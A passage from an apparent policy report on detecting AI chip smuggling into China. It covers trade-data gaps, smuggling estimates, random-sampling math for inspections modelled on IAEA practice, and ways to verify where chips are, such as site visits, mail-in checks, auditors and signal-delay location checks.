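Governments also publish import and export statistics. Since one country's exports should appear as another's imports, an analyst can compare the two countries' figures and look for goods that only one of them recorded.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Taiwan's reported exports of servers to China with China's reported imports from Taiwan. The value China reported was 75 times higher. As the article explains, much of this gap has an ordinary cause. China records imports by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them. If a Malaysian company buys a server made in Taiwan and sends it to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

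The ratio is therefore good evidence that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but it isn't evidence that anyone broke the law. The tariff category includes ordinary servers, which a Chinese bank can legally buy from a distributor in Singapore. The exact figure of 75 is also of limited use, because Taiwan ships few servers directly to China and the small denominator makes the ratio large.

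To pick out the AI servers, Nanos and colleagues divided the value of shipments by the number of units. On the routes through Malaysia and Indonesia, the average was $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and it rose sharply in 2026, exceeding the average for servers going to the United States. An ordinary server might cost $10,000. If an AI server costs $450,000, an average of $400,000 means that about 89 percent of the units were AI servers. If the AI units were instead complete racks at $3 million each, and the rest were ordinary servers, 13 percent would be enough to produce the same average. In either case, nearly all the money went on AI hardware. The average price is therefore strong evidence of how much was spent on AI hardware, but much weaker evidence of how many AI units were shipped.

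Even an AI server may have reached China legally, because BIS now considers licenses for H200s shipped there from the United States. If a manufacturer assembles an H200 server in Taiwan and sells it this way, Taiwan will count an export to the United States and China may count an import from Taiwan, so lawful sales would widen the gap between the two countries' figures. But they wouldn't explain expensive servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia, because BIS presumes it will deny reexports of such chips to China. The price evidence from those two routes is therefore more convincing than the 75-fold ratio. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, which would be about 220,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server.

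Epoch AI made a similar comparison for Malaysia alone. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price in the Zheng case, about $227,000 per server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 14,000 servers, or 113,000 chips. Malaysian exporters have more reason to conceal this trade than Chinese importers do, because declaring that AI servers are going to China means admitting to a possible violation, while selling the chips is legal in China.

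Several innocent causes could account for part of this difference. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out, but that normally adds only a few percent. Servers that leave in December may arrive in January and be counted in the next year's imports. Some countries leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone. China would record a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia would record it as an export to Singapore. This last effect could be large, and we can't rule it out from the totals alone.

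A sudden increase in trade is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those machines may have continued to China. But companies were building large data centers in Malaysia, and buyers had reason to import before May, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

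Trade statistics are probably most useful for helping officials decide where to look next. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If expensive servers keep arriving in China through Japan or Turkey in 2027, BIS will have a reason to send officers to those countries. But the totals don't include buyers' names, so BIS still won't know whom the officers should visit.

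### Small shipments in customs records

Some countries' customs records for individual shipments are available, often from commercial data companies, and can name the buyer. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traveled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) had earlier found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060, an average of $107,000 each. One trail led from Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China. A seller who searched for the customer's name would have had a good chance of finding the connection.

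These are some of the best-documented small lots. Comparing national totals would not have revealed them, because all 50 shipments together come to less than half of one percent of the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian figures. But they don't prove that small lots are typical, because both groups could count only shipments whose records named the chip. A professional smuggler with a large order is presumably more careful about paperwork than a trader with one server.

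Buyers' records can also reveal sales. C4ADS searched Chinese government documents and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were hidden inside larger contracts worth millions of dollars and went through companies without the usual credentials. Procurement documents identify the final user, which American export filings almost never do in a smuggling case. They give less information about how the chips reached China, and they cover only institutions that must publish their contracts.

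### Estimating the total

Epoch AI published the most careful public estimate of the whole trade in April 2026. It estimated with 90 percent confidence that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s was smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the amount smuggled in two ways. The first starts with the alleged diversions, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total, reduces them for claims that may be false or overstated, and divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters have detected. A simplified version counts three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the disputed Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases, which leaves about 190,000. Epoch AI's median guess is that 80 percent of what is reported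 is accurate, which reduces the figure to 152,000. If a quarter of all smuggling has been detected, the true total is about 610,000, compared with Epoch AI's median of 530,000 from the full model.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. With the same 152,000, a rate of 80 percent gives a total of 190,000, and a rate of 10 percent gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI reports nearly the same full range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips. Epoch AI based its guess partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Its upper limit for the rate is 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

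The second method starts from the sellers in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for chips that buyers import themselves. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, or about 118,000 chips. If vendors handle 82 percent of the trade, the total is about 144,000 chips. For both years together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

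Epoch AI then ran many random simulations of each method and averaged the results, giving the first method more weight. The combined range is narrower than either method's own range because the two methods rarely produce unusually low results together. This narrowing assumes that the methods' errors are independent, but they share some evidence, including the same three brokers from press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

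Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. Grunewald and Fist (CNAS, 2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. As a check on supply, CNAS also calculated that Chinese online listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, if sellers were telling the truth. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. He started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI also took its assumptions about vendors from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS work could affect all three estimates.

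Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a higher figure, based on the firm's own supply chain data. They write that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which would be about 1.2 million H100s if a server of eight draws ten kilowatts. The figure includes much of 2026, so it could be consistent with Epoch AI's median if smuggling continued to grow.

Both 300,000 and 1.6 million are large enough to justify more checks, so the difference may matter little to an agency with few inspectors. Neither number measures what fraction of the chips left in small lots.

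### Bank reports and informants

When records suggest that chips are missing, investigators usually need someone who saw part of the transaction, such as a bank, to identify a suspect. American banks must already report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including suspected export violations, normally within 30 days. In November 2023, BIS and the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, asked banks to mark reports of suspected export violations with a special phrase so that investigators could find them among the more than four million suspicious transaction reports that arrive each year.

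The $5,000 limit is low enough to include the purchase of a single H100, but the bank has to suspect something before it applies. A company like Janford Realtor should look strange to a bank that knows its customer, but a payment of $230,000 from Hong Kong to a computer dealer in California looks like ordinary business. Banks see names and amounts but seldom what was bought, so they will probably notice a small buyer only after several payments or when investigators have given them a name.

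Employees, drivers and warehouse workers often know more than these records contain. The Treasury already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in money laundering and sanctions cases, if those penalties exceed $1 million. A penalty for an export violation can count toward the award if the same information led to it. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give BIS its own reward program, with awards of 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects.

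Rewards based on fines work best for large schemes, which involve many people who could talk and a central company that may have enough money to pay. A case about one $227,000 server might bring a fine of twice its value, or $454,000, which is below the Treasury's $1 million minimum. Under the Senate bill, the informant could receive between $45,000 and $136,000, a lot of money for a warehouse worker, but only if BIS collects the fine. Smugglers abroad often don't pay. A modest fixed reward for each chip that officials recover would give people a reason to report a reseller with a few servers, even when there is nobody to fine.

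## Choosing which chips and buyers to check

Tips, bank reports and trade statistics lead officials to some suspects, but most small buyers will never appear in any of them. BIS has too few officers to visit everyone else. One option is to pick chips to check at random. A random sample of a few hundred can reveal that thousands of chips are missing, though it will rarely catch someone who resells a single server.

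### How many random checks it takes

Suppose a registry lists S chips with their current owners, and N of those chips have secretly gone elsewhere. An official draws one chip at random and asks its owner to produce it. The chance of drawing a diverted chip is N/S, so the chance of missing is 1 − N/S. After n independent draws, the chance that every check has missed is

(1 − N/S)ⁿ

The detection probability, p, is the chance that at least one check finds a diverted chip. To reach a chosen p, the official needs enough draws to bring the chance of missing every time down to 1 − p. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

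n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS used this formula in its 2023 plan for random inspections. It estimated that 1 million controlled chips had been exported, and it wanted to detect a loss of 10,000, roughly enough for a large training cluster. For a 90 percent chance of detecting that loss, n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229 checks.

When the diverted share is small, n is close to 2.3 × S/N, so the number of checks doubles if the stock doubles or if the loss that officials want to detect halves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same logic to argue that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough, because anyone training a leading model needs so many chips.

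A sample cannot detect chips that disappear after it ends. CNAS wanted 90 percent assurance for every six-month period, which takes two samples a year, or about 460 checks. It rounded this to one check a year for every 2,000 chips. The same fraction works for a larger stock if the goal is still to detect 10,000 missing chips, so a stock of 10 million would need about 5,000 checks a year.

The stock of AI chips has grown a great deal since 2023. Data centers worldwide held about 20 million of them, a number expected to double roughly every nine months, according to a July 2026 *New York Times* article quoted in the chip industry newsletter *Weekly*. Many of these chips never left the United States. If 4 million were registered exports, CNAS's standard would require about 1,840 checks a year. BIS also completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, but for all products combined.

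### What the 2023 plan would cost

CNAS estimated an annual cost of about $11 million, which hardly depends on the number of inspections. The total is $10.9 million for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000, because each extra inspection adds only about $200. The average cost per inspection would therefore fall from nearly $22,000 to about $2,400. The staff, the main expense, could do 30,000 inspections a year, and another $800,000 would maintain a reserve of 100 spare chips to lend to owners.

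These figures are rough. CNAS also says that 30,000 inspections would cost $10 million to $12 million, but at $200 each the total comes to almost $17 million. A few months earlier, Schneider and colleagues estimated that 5,000 inspections would cost under $5 million a year. No agency has tested any of these estimates, and in September 2026 Avellar still classed random requests for chips as a method nobody uses to verify export controls.

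### Small diversions are hard to find at random

The number of checks rises quickly as the loss gets smaller. The table assumes a stock of 1 million chips and a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that is missing. (The last two rows use a version of the formula in which the official never draws the same chip twice.)

| Diverted chips | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 229 |
| 1,000 | about 2,300 |
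| 100 | about 23,000 |
| 10 | about 206,000 |
| 1 | 900,000 |

With 460 checks a year, BIS would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding even one of 100 diverted chips. CNAS hoped that enforcement could hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, so BIS could not have used CNAS's sampling plan to confirm that the policy had succeeded.

Random checks also do little to deter a person with one eight-chip server. If inspectors draw 460 chips at random from a million, the chance of picking any of those eight is about 0.4 percent. If the fine were $454,000, twice the price of the server, the expected fine would be under $1,700. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the seller would gain more than $110,000 before expenses. The threat of prison adds to the risk, but probably not enough to outweigh that gain.

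By contrast, a large smuggling network that has diverted 10,000 chips can expect four or five of them to be selected in a year of 460 checks, and each time it has to hide that the chip is missing.

### Imperfect checks and clean results

The formula assumes that an inspector always recognizes a diverted chip. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, divides detection into two necessary steps, each with its own probability. The selection probability is the chance that the sample includes a defective item, and the identification probability is the chance that the inspector's test shows the item is defective.

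If smugglers use replicas or altered labels and a check catches them only half the time, each check in the CNAS example has a 0.5 percent chance of detecting smuggling instead of 1 percent. The number of checks needed rises from 229 to about 460 for a single sample, or about 920 a year if the sample is repeated every six months. If the replicas always pass, no sample is large enough to detect them. Spending on a better test can be worth as much as spending on more inspections.

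If 229 good checks found every chip in place, BIS could say that a loss of 10,000 or more from a stock of a million would have shown up nine times out of ten. It could not say that nothing was missing. The North American Plant Protection Organization, which advises governments on inspecting imported plants, makes the same point about insects and diseases: "Sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent." With the same nine-in-ten confidence, n checks that find every chip in place set an upper limit of about 2.3/n on the missing share. After 460 such checks, the limit is 0.5 percent of the stock, or 5,000 chips. After 2,300, it is 1,000 chips.

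Some honest owners will fail a check too, for example because they forgot to update the registry. If 1 percent of them do, 229 checks will produce about two false alarms, the same as the number of diverted chips the sample would find if 10,000 were missing. BIS can therefore learn very little from a first failure until somebody investigates it. Under the IAEA's procedure for this, inspectors who find a defect calculate a follow-up sample.

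### The exemption for eight chips or fewer

The exemption that CNAS suggested would last only while purchases of eight chips or fewer remain a small part of the market. But 1,250 purchases of eight chips add up to 10,000 chips, the loss that the program is supposed to detect. That is only 1 percent of a stock of 1 million, so the exempt purchases could meet CNAS's condition and still supply a whole training cluster.

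The exemption would also save little. Suppose 20,000 small buyers each own one server with eight chips, or 160,000 chips in all. At one check per 2,000 chips, BIS would inspect 80 of their chips a year, at an added cost of about $16,000. Each buyer would receive a request about once every 250 years on average.

The better argument for exempting small buyers is that a request is harder on them. A data center with thousands of chips has technicians and spares, while a university laboratory may have to stop its work. CNAS's reserve of spare chips would reduce that burden, since BIS could lend the laboratory a replacement. An exemption would let smugglers know in advance which purchases nobody will inspect, so it seems better to keep small buyers in the draw and help the few who are chosen.

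If BIS did exempt them, the limit of eight chips would have to apply to each buyer's total, not to each purchase.

### Drawing buyers instead of chips

BIS could also visit buyers drawn at random from a list. Imagine again 20,000 small buyers with eight chips each, and suppose that 1,250 of them are front companies that have sent their chips to China. Each visit has a 6.25 percent chance of reaching a front, so BIS would need about 36 visits (ln(0.1) / ln(0.9375)) for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. At the pace of BIS's overseas officers in 2025, that is about three months' work for one person.

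This takes far fewer than 229 checks because BIS has narrowed the search. The 10,000 diverted chips make up 1 percent of the whole stock but 6.25 percent of the chips owned by small buyers. Drawing chips from the small buyers alone would also take 36 checks, since every buyer in this example owns the same number of chips.

If BIS picks chips at random, a data center with 10,000 of them is 1,250 times as likely to be selected as a university with eight. This makes sense if the aim is to estimate how much hardware is missing. To measure missing computing power, BIS could weight the selection by total processing performance, so that a GB300 would be 3.8 times as likely to be selected as an H100. Picking buyers at random instead gives each buyer the same chance and is the better way to look for small front companies.

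The 36 visits would find two or three fronts on average and leave more than 1,240 undiscovered. The value of the visits depends on whether investigators can follow a shared director, payer or warehouse from those few fronts to the rest.

Sampling buyers also gets harder as fronts become rarer. If 125 fronts held 1,000 chips in total, BIS would need about 365 visits. With 13 fronts and about 100 chips, it would need over 3,200 visits, far more than the end-use checks it now completes in a year.

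### Checking risky groups more often

Officials can divide the stock of chips into groups, which statisticians call strata, and sample some more heavily than others. Most would visit a trading firm founded last month more often than a well-known American cloud company. CNAS proposed more inspections for risky purchasers and fewer for trusted ones. Avellar suggests trying the method first in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

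Suppose that trusted companies own 900,000 chips, new or obscure companies own 100,000, and BIS can make 229 checks. The table compares three ways of dividing the checks between the two groups. In the middle column, officials are right that new or obscure companies are riskier, and 8,000 of the 10,000 diverted chips came from them. In the last column, officials are wrong, and all 10,000 came from trusted companies.

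| Checks on trusted and risky groups | Chance of detection if officials are right | Chance if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 206 and 23, in proportion to chips | 91% | 90% |
| 114 and 115 | over 99.9% | 72% |
| 0 and 229 | over 99.9% | 0% |

The even split does almost as well as the last option when the officials are right and gives them a good chance when they are wrong. If they were certain of their view, they could reach 90 percent with 28 checks, all in the risky group. But the largest alleged diversions so far involved customers that looked like serious companies. If prosecutors are right about Company-1 in the Super Micro case, a system that treated every big, established buyer as safe would have missed half of the computing power in the documented cases.

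Smugglers can also learn how BIS chooses which companies to check. A network with twenty front companies will notice which ones get visits, even if BIS keeps its scoring secret. If officers visit only companies less than a year old, the network can buy older ones. A minimum rate of random checks in every group means that no type of company is completely safe from a visit.

Random checks also let officials test how well they choose targets. If 4 percent of the chips in targeted checks are missing and only 0.5 percent of those in random checks are, the targeting works. If both rates are 1 percent, the officials are doing no better than chance. An agency that makes only targeted checks can't make this comparison, because it never looks at the buyers it considers safe. BIS currently chooses most of its end-use checks by risk, so it can't tell from the results how common diversion is among other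 buyers.

### Nuclear inspectors

The IAEA has used this kind of sampling for decades to verify that governments have not taken nuclear material from declared sites. Its formula, rewritten in the letters used above, is

n = S × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/N))

Here S is the number of items in a group, and N is the smallest number a government would have to take to obtain a set amount of material. This version is an approximation and assumes that inspectors don't test the same item twice. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that an exact calculation needs at most three fewer items in any case that matters for safeguards. With CNAS's numbers, the IAEA formula gives about 230 checks.

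The set amount is called a significant quantity, roughly enough to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for low-enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, works through an example with 100 fuel assemblies that each contain 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. A government would have to replace 15 of them with dummies to collect 75 kilograms. Inspectors count all 100 assemblies. For a 50 percent chance of detecting the dummies, they also pick five assemblies at random and test whether they contain nuclear material.

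The agency adjusts its target to the danger. According to Geist, it aims for 90 percent with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50 percent with less dangerous material, and 20 percent when inspectors are only verifying the seals on that less dangerous material. BIS could similarly aim for 90 percent with the newest chips and 50 percent with old A100s, which would cut the number of A100 checks by 70 percent.

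Inspectors also have to choose when to check. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, governments normally get at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week elsewhere. The agency may make some inspections without notice, and chooses some dates at random. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also recommends short notice, random timing and random sampling for AI chips.

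The comparison has limits. Nuclear inspectors work under agreements with governments, which have to let them in. A private company in Malaysia has made no such agreement with BIS, though it may cooperate to keep buying American chips. A chip threshold is also harder to choose than a significant quantity. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the number of chips that makes a cluster dangerous changes with every new generation of hardware and every improvement in training.

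### Customs inspectors

American customs officials use random samples for a different purpose, to measure how many importers follow the rules. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) set up the framework for its Compliance Measurement program in 1995. CBP says the program draws a random sample of import transactions and weights the results statistically to estimate compliance among all importers. The agency samples some groups more heavily than others according to security risk, workload and past compliance.

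In fiscal 2010, importers filed more than 28 million entry summaries, the forms that describe their goods. From its sample, CBP estimated that 98.9 percent of that year's imports complied with American trade law in all material respects. For fiscal 2012, the estimate fell to 96.46 percent, below the goal of 98 percent, according to STR Trade Report's *CBP Reports Decline in Compliance, Supply Chain Security Measures*. CBP blamed the decline on importers putting goods in the wrong tariff category. These figures are old, but they show that a government can use random checks to track the rate of violations across millions of transactions.

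The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, runs a smaller program for seafood. NOAA's *Percent of Seafood Import Monitoring Program import records that are compliant* explains that auditors draw a random sample of shipments, verify the documents and refer any concerns to law enforcement.

Customs officers can open imported containers before they leave American ports, an advantage BIS lacks. Most of the violations customs counts are paperwork mistakes. A smuggler who lies consistently in every document might pass this kind of audit, so BIS would need to examine the chips themselves.

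### When the assumptions fail

The formula requires a complete registry. If the registry lists 800,000 of a million exported chips, 229 clean checks give BIS reason to think that fewer than 8,000 of the listed chips are missing. They provide no information about the other 200,000, which a smuggler would prefer. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where, as Avellar recounts, the IAEA relied heavily on inspections of known facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons program in the late 1980s. The agency later began to combine inspections with a wider range of information about each country. For chips, officials would have to compare the registry with manufacturers' production records and with what sellers in China are offering.

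The draws also have to be independent. Checking several chips on one trip to a data center saves money but adds less information than checking the same number at separate sites. Suppose BIS checks 232 chips by visiting 29 owners who each have one eight-chip server and examining every chip. If smugglers divert whole servers, this amounts to 29 draws, and the chance of finding a 1 percent loss falls from 90 percent to about 25 percent. Plant inspectors face a similar problem when insects gather in a few boxes, and NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* has a separate method for clustered pests.

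Owners who work together can also undermine independence by sharing hardware. For example, ten front companies could share one real server and move it to whichever company expects an inspector. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and counters it by inspecting two or more sites at the same time or within a short period. Checking each chip's built-in identifier would also help, if smugglers can't copy it.

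Finally, someone has to account for every chip in the sample. Some owners will say that their chips broke, and it is unclear how many such reports BIS should expect. CNAS assumed that 5 percent of chips fail each year, which would mean about 23 of 460. But Avellar cites a study of A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center that found a replacement rate of only 0.45 percent, which would mean about two.

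Some owners won't answer, and officers will be too busy to visit others. BIS shouldn't replace these cases with chips that are easier to reach, because the owners of diverted chips are the most likely to stay silent, and replacing them could remove most of the evidence from the sample. BIS should count a chip as missing until its owner produces it or proves what happened to it. The agency's record is a concern, since its officers never carried out some of the checks it had selected in China and Hong Kong.

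### Sampling when smuggling is already large

In 2023 the CNAS researchers guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips into China that year. A program that would raise an alarm at 10,000 chips made sense at that scale. Epoch AI now estimates that about 280,000 chips reached China illegally in 2025. That is an average of 140,000 every six months, or 14 times the CNAS threshold.

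If a registry covered every chip in the world and BIS chose chips at random, weighted by computing power, about 76 checks would give a 90 percent chance of selecting a smuggled one. This assumes Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled share, 3 percent. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, the same chance would take about 174 checks. In practice, the smuggled share should be higher, because a registry of exports would leave out the many chips that stay in the United States.

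Even at the low end of the range, the chance that 460 such draws would all miss the diverted chips is less than 0.3 percent. If BIS made 460 checks and found nothing wrong, the most likely explanations would therefore be that the diverted chips were never in the registry or that owners had fooled the inspectors.

BIS could still learn a lot by measuring how often chips are diverted, as customs officials do with import violations. For example, it could check 2,000 randomly chosen chips sold in 2027. If 20 were missing, the estimated rate would be 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 percent. If BIS repeated this for each year's sales, and separately for small and large buyers, it would see whether the November 2026 rule had reduced diversion and whether smugglers were turning to small lots.

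## Checking that a selected chip is where it should be

Once BIS has selected a chip or a buyer, someone has to check that the hardware is where it should be. An official or a private auditor can visit it, the owner can mail it in or show it on video, or the chip can prove its approximate location over the internet. Several of these methods work well for a data center but are awkward for a laboratory with one server.

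### Visits to the site

The government's standard method is the end-use check. In a pre-license check, an officer visits a company that has applied to buy chips and confirms that it exists and that its application is truthful. In a post-shipment check, the officer asks to see the delivered chips and how the buyer is using them. A pre-license visit can reveal that a company seeking eight chips has only an empty office, but a company that passes can still resell the chips once they arrive.

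CNAS puts the cost of BIS staff at $300,000 a year each, including overheads. If an officer at that cost makes 150 visits a year, each visit costs about $2,000. That is $250 per chip for a single eight-chip server, or 25 cents per chip at a site with 8,000 chips. Officers are also scarce. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* notes that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

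A thorough inspector arrives without notice, counts the servers and picks a few at random. Staff switch them on and run a command that displays each chip's built-in serial number, and the inspector compares the numbers with the sales record. If half of a thousand servers are dummies, four random picks will include at least one dummy 94 percent of the time. If only one in ten is a dummy, the inspector needs 22 picks for a 90 percent chance of finding one. At a laboratory with one server, the inspector can check the serial numbers of all eight chips.

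A dishonest owner could alter the software to display the right numbers. To prevent this, the inspector can supply a random number and have the chip sign it. Recent Nvidia chips contain a secret key for this purpose. Only the holder of the key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

It is very important that inspectors arrive unannounced. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly knew about the Commerce Department's visit early enough to relabel their dummy servers. Even a surprise visit proves only that the chips were there that day and reveals little about who uses them remotely. An owner can also refuse entry, as Megaspeed did, and a small laboratory may be closed. Avellar considers site visits effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

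### Mailing a chip to a government office

Under CNAS's 2023 plan, owners would mail in their chips for inspection instead of having inspectors visit. Every two weeks, BIS would draw identifiers from the registry and tell the owners to mail those chips to one of 30 American commercial offices around the world. Staff there would spend less than ten minutes on each chip, reading its identifier, photographing it to look for tampering, and checking the package receipt to see where it came from. They would send it back within a day or two. The owner wouldn't be sending any data with the chip, because an AI chip's memory loses its contents without power.

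The deadline has to be too short for anyone to bring the chip back from another country. CNAS assumed that bringing one back from China in time would be too difficult or too easy to detect. That is probably right if a smuggler has sold the chip to a stranger, because the smuggler no longer controls it. It is less convincing if a Chinese company has moved chips from its own Malaysian subsidiary to Shenzhen, because an employee could fly back with one in a few hours.

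Data center operators might object to losing chips, even briefly. CNAS replied that operators already replace broken chips all the time. On Titan, an American supercomputer, chips failed about once every three years on average, although the manufacturer's specification implied once every 16 years. CNAS assumed a similar gap for A100s and estimated that 5 percent fail each year. A data center with 2,000 chips would then replace about 100 a year and remove only one for inspection. Even at the 0.45 percent replacement rate that Avellar cites, it would replace nine chips for each one it removed for inspection.

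The argument doesn't apply to small owners, who rarely replace a chip. Even if BIS lent a laboratory a chip from its reserve, the laboratory might have to pay a technician to install it, which would cost more than the $50 postage.

Newer hardware also makes the plan harder for large owners. Many of Nvidia's recent systems have AI chips on the same circuit board as another processor, so an owner would have to mail the whole board.

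### Live video

In a video inspection, the inspector calls with little warning and directs someone at the site to walk from the entrance to the server, open it and read out the labels. An hour of an official's time costs about $150, based on CNAS's staff costs. The method suits small buyers because a graduate student with a phone can do the on-site part. At a large site, the inspector can view a few servers out of a thousand but can't be sure what is in the next room.

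The owner can stage the scene in another building or, as Avellar warns, generate the video with AI. Having the chip sign a random number during the call would prove that the owner has access to the real chip, but that chip could be in Shenzhen while the camera shows a copy in Kuala Lumpur.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. His team judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. Video, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security. For a single server, a video call may still be worth its low price if officials treat a call that shows the server as weak evidence and a refusal as a reason to visit.

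### Private auditors

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposes that importers hire private auditors to do the inspections. BIS would accredit the auditors and approve their plans. The auditors would make random site visits, report evidence of violations, and face penalties if they failed to carry out their plans. Candidates include accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, and chip manufacturers. BIS could waive a license for importers who hire an auditor, or make an audit a condition of the license. The rule of November 2026 requires licenses for most buyers in five countries, so BIS could add the condition to those licenses without waiting for Congress.

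Grunewald estimates that 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The visits would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per visit and $2.50 per chip. BIS would need 6 to 14 employees to supervise the program.

The 95 percent figure depends on auditors visiting large sites more often, and a randomly chosen chip is usually at a large site, so the figure implies little about small owners. If there were 20,000 small owners, auditors would reach about 2 percent of them in six months even if they spent all 420 visits on them. Visiting every small owner once a year would cost $60 million, which over 160,000 chips is $375 per chip, or a little over 1 percent of the price.

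The larger weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a diversion loses a customer, and one known to be lenient may gain several. Prosecutors say that one of the Super Micro defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS can revoke an auditor's accreditation, but only after it finds out that the auditor missed something. A manufacturer acting as auditor has a different conflict of interest, because it would be investigating people who buy its chips.

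BIS could reduce the problem by collecting the fees itself and assigning auditors at random, so that importers neither choose nor pay their auditors. Officers could also repeat a small share of the audits without telling the auditors which ones. Both changes would cost money, and random assignment would weaken the price competition that IAPS hopes for. They still seem necessary, especially for small buyers, where a $3,000 fee gives an auditor little reason to ask difficult questions.

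### Measuring distance by signal delay

A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the sender is nearby. In a delay-based check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures the round-trip time. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s.

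Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 300 km × (milliseconds ÷ 2)

Suppose an importer declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there gets a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 600 kilometers away. It isn't in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. But it could be in Singapore, which is about 300 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur.

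| Fastest reply to Kuala Lumpur | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | No |
| 17 milliseconds | 2,550 km | Barely |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | Yes |
| 133 milliseconds | about 20,000 km | Yes, or anywhere else on Earth |

Real signals are slower than this. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and busy networks add delays, so the landmark sends many requests and keeps the fastest reply. Signing the reply also takes time. Ten milliseconds would add 1,500 kilometers to the limit, unless the manufacturer can guarantee a minimum signing time for the landmark to subtract. Using several landmarks in different places narrows the area further.

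An owner can delay a chip's replies but can't speed them up, so the chip can seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that a long delay would produce a range of possible locations covering most of the globe, which is itself suspicious. A smuggler could also try to copy the chip's secret key and use it on an ordinary computer near the landmark, but extracting the key from the chip would take highly specialized tools. A large smuggling network might pay for that if one method worked on thousands of chips, but someone reselling eight would not.

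GPS is less suitable, because satellite signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data center's walls.

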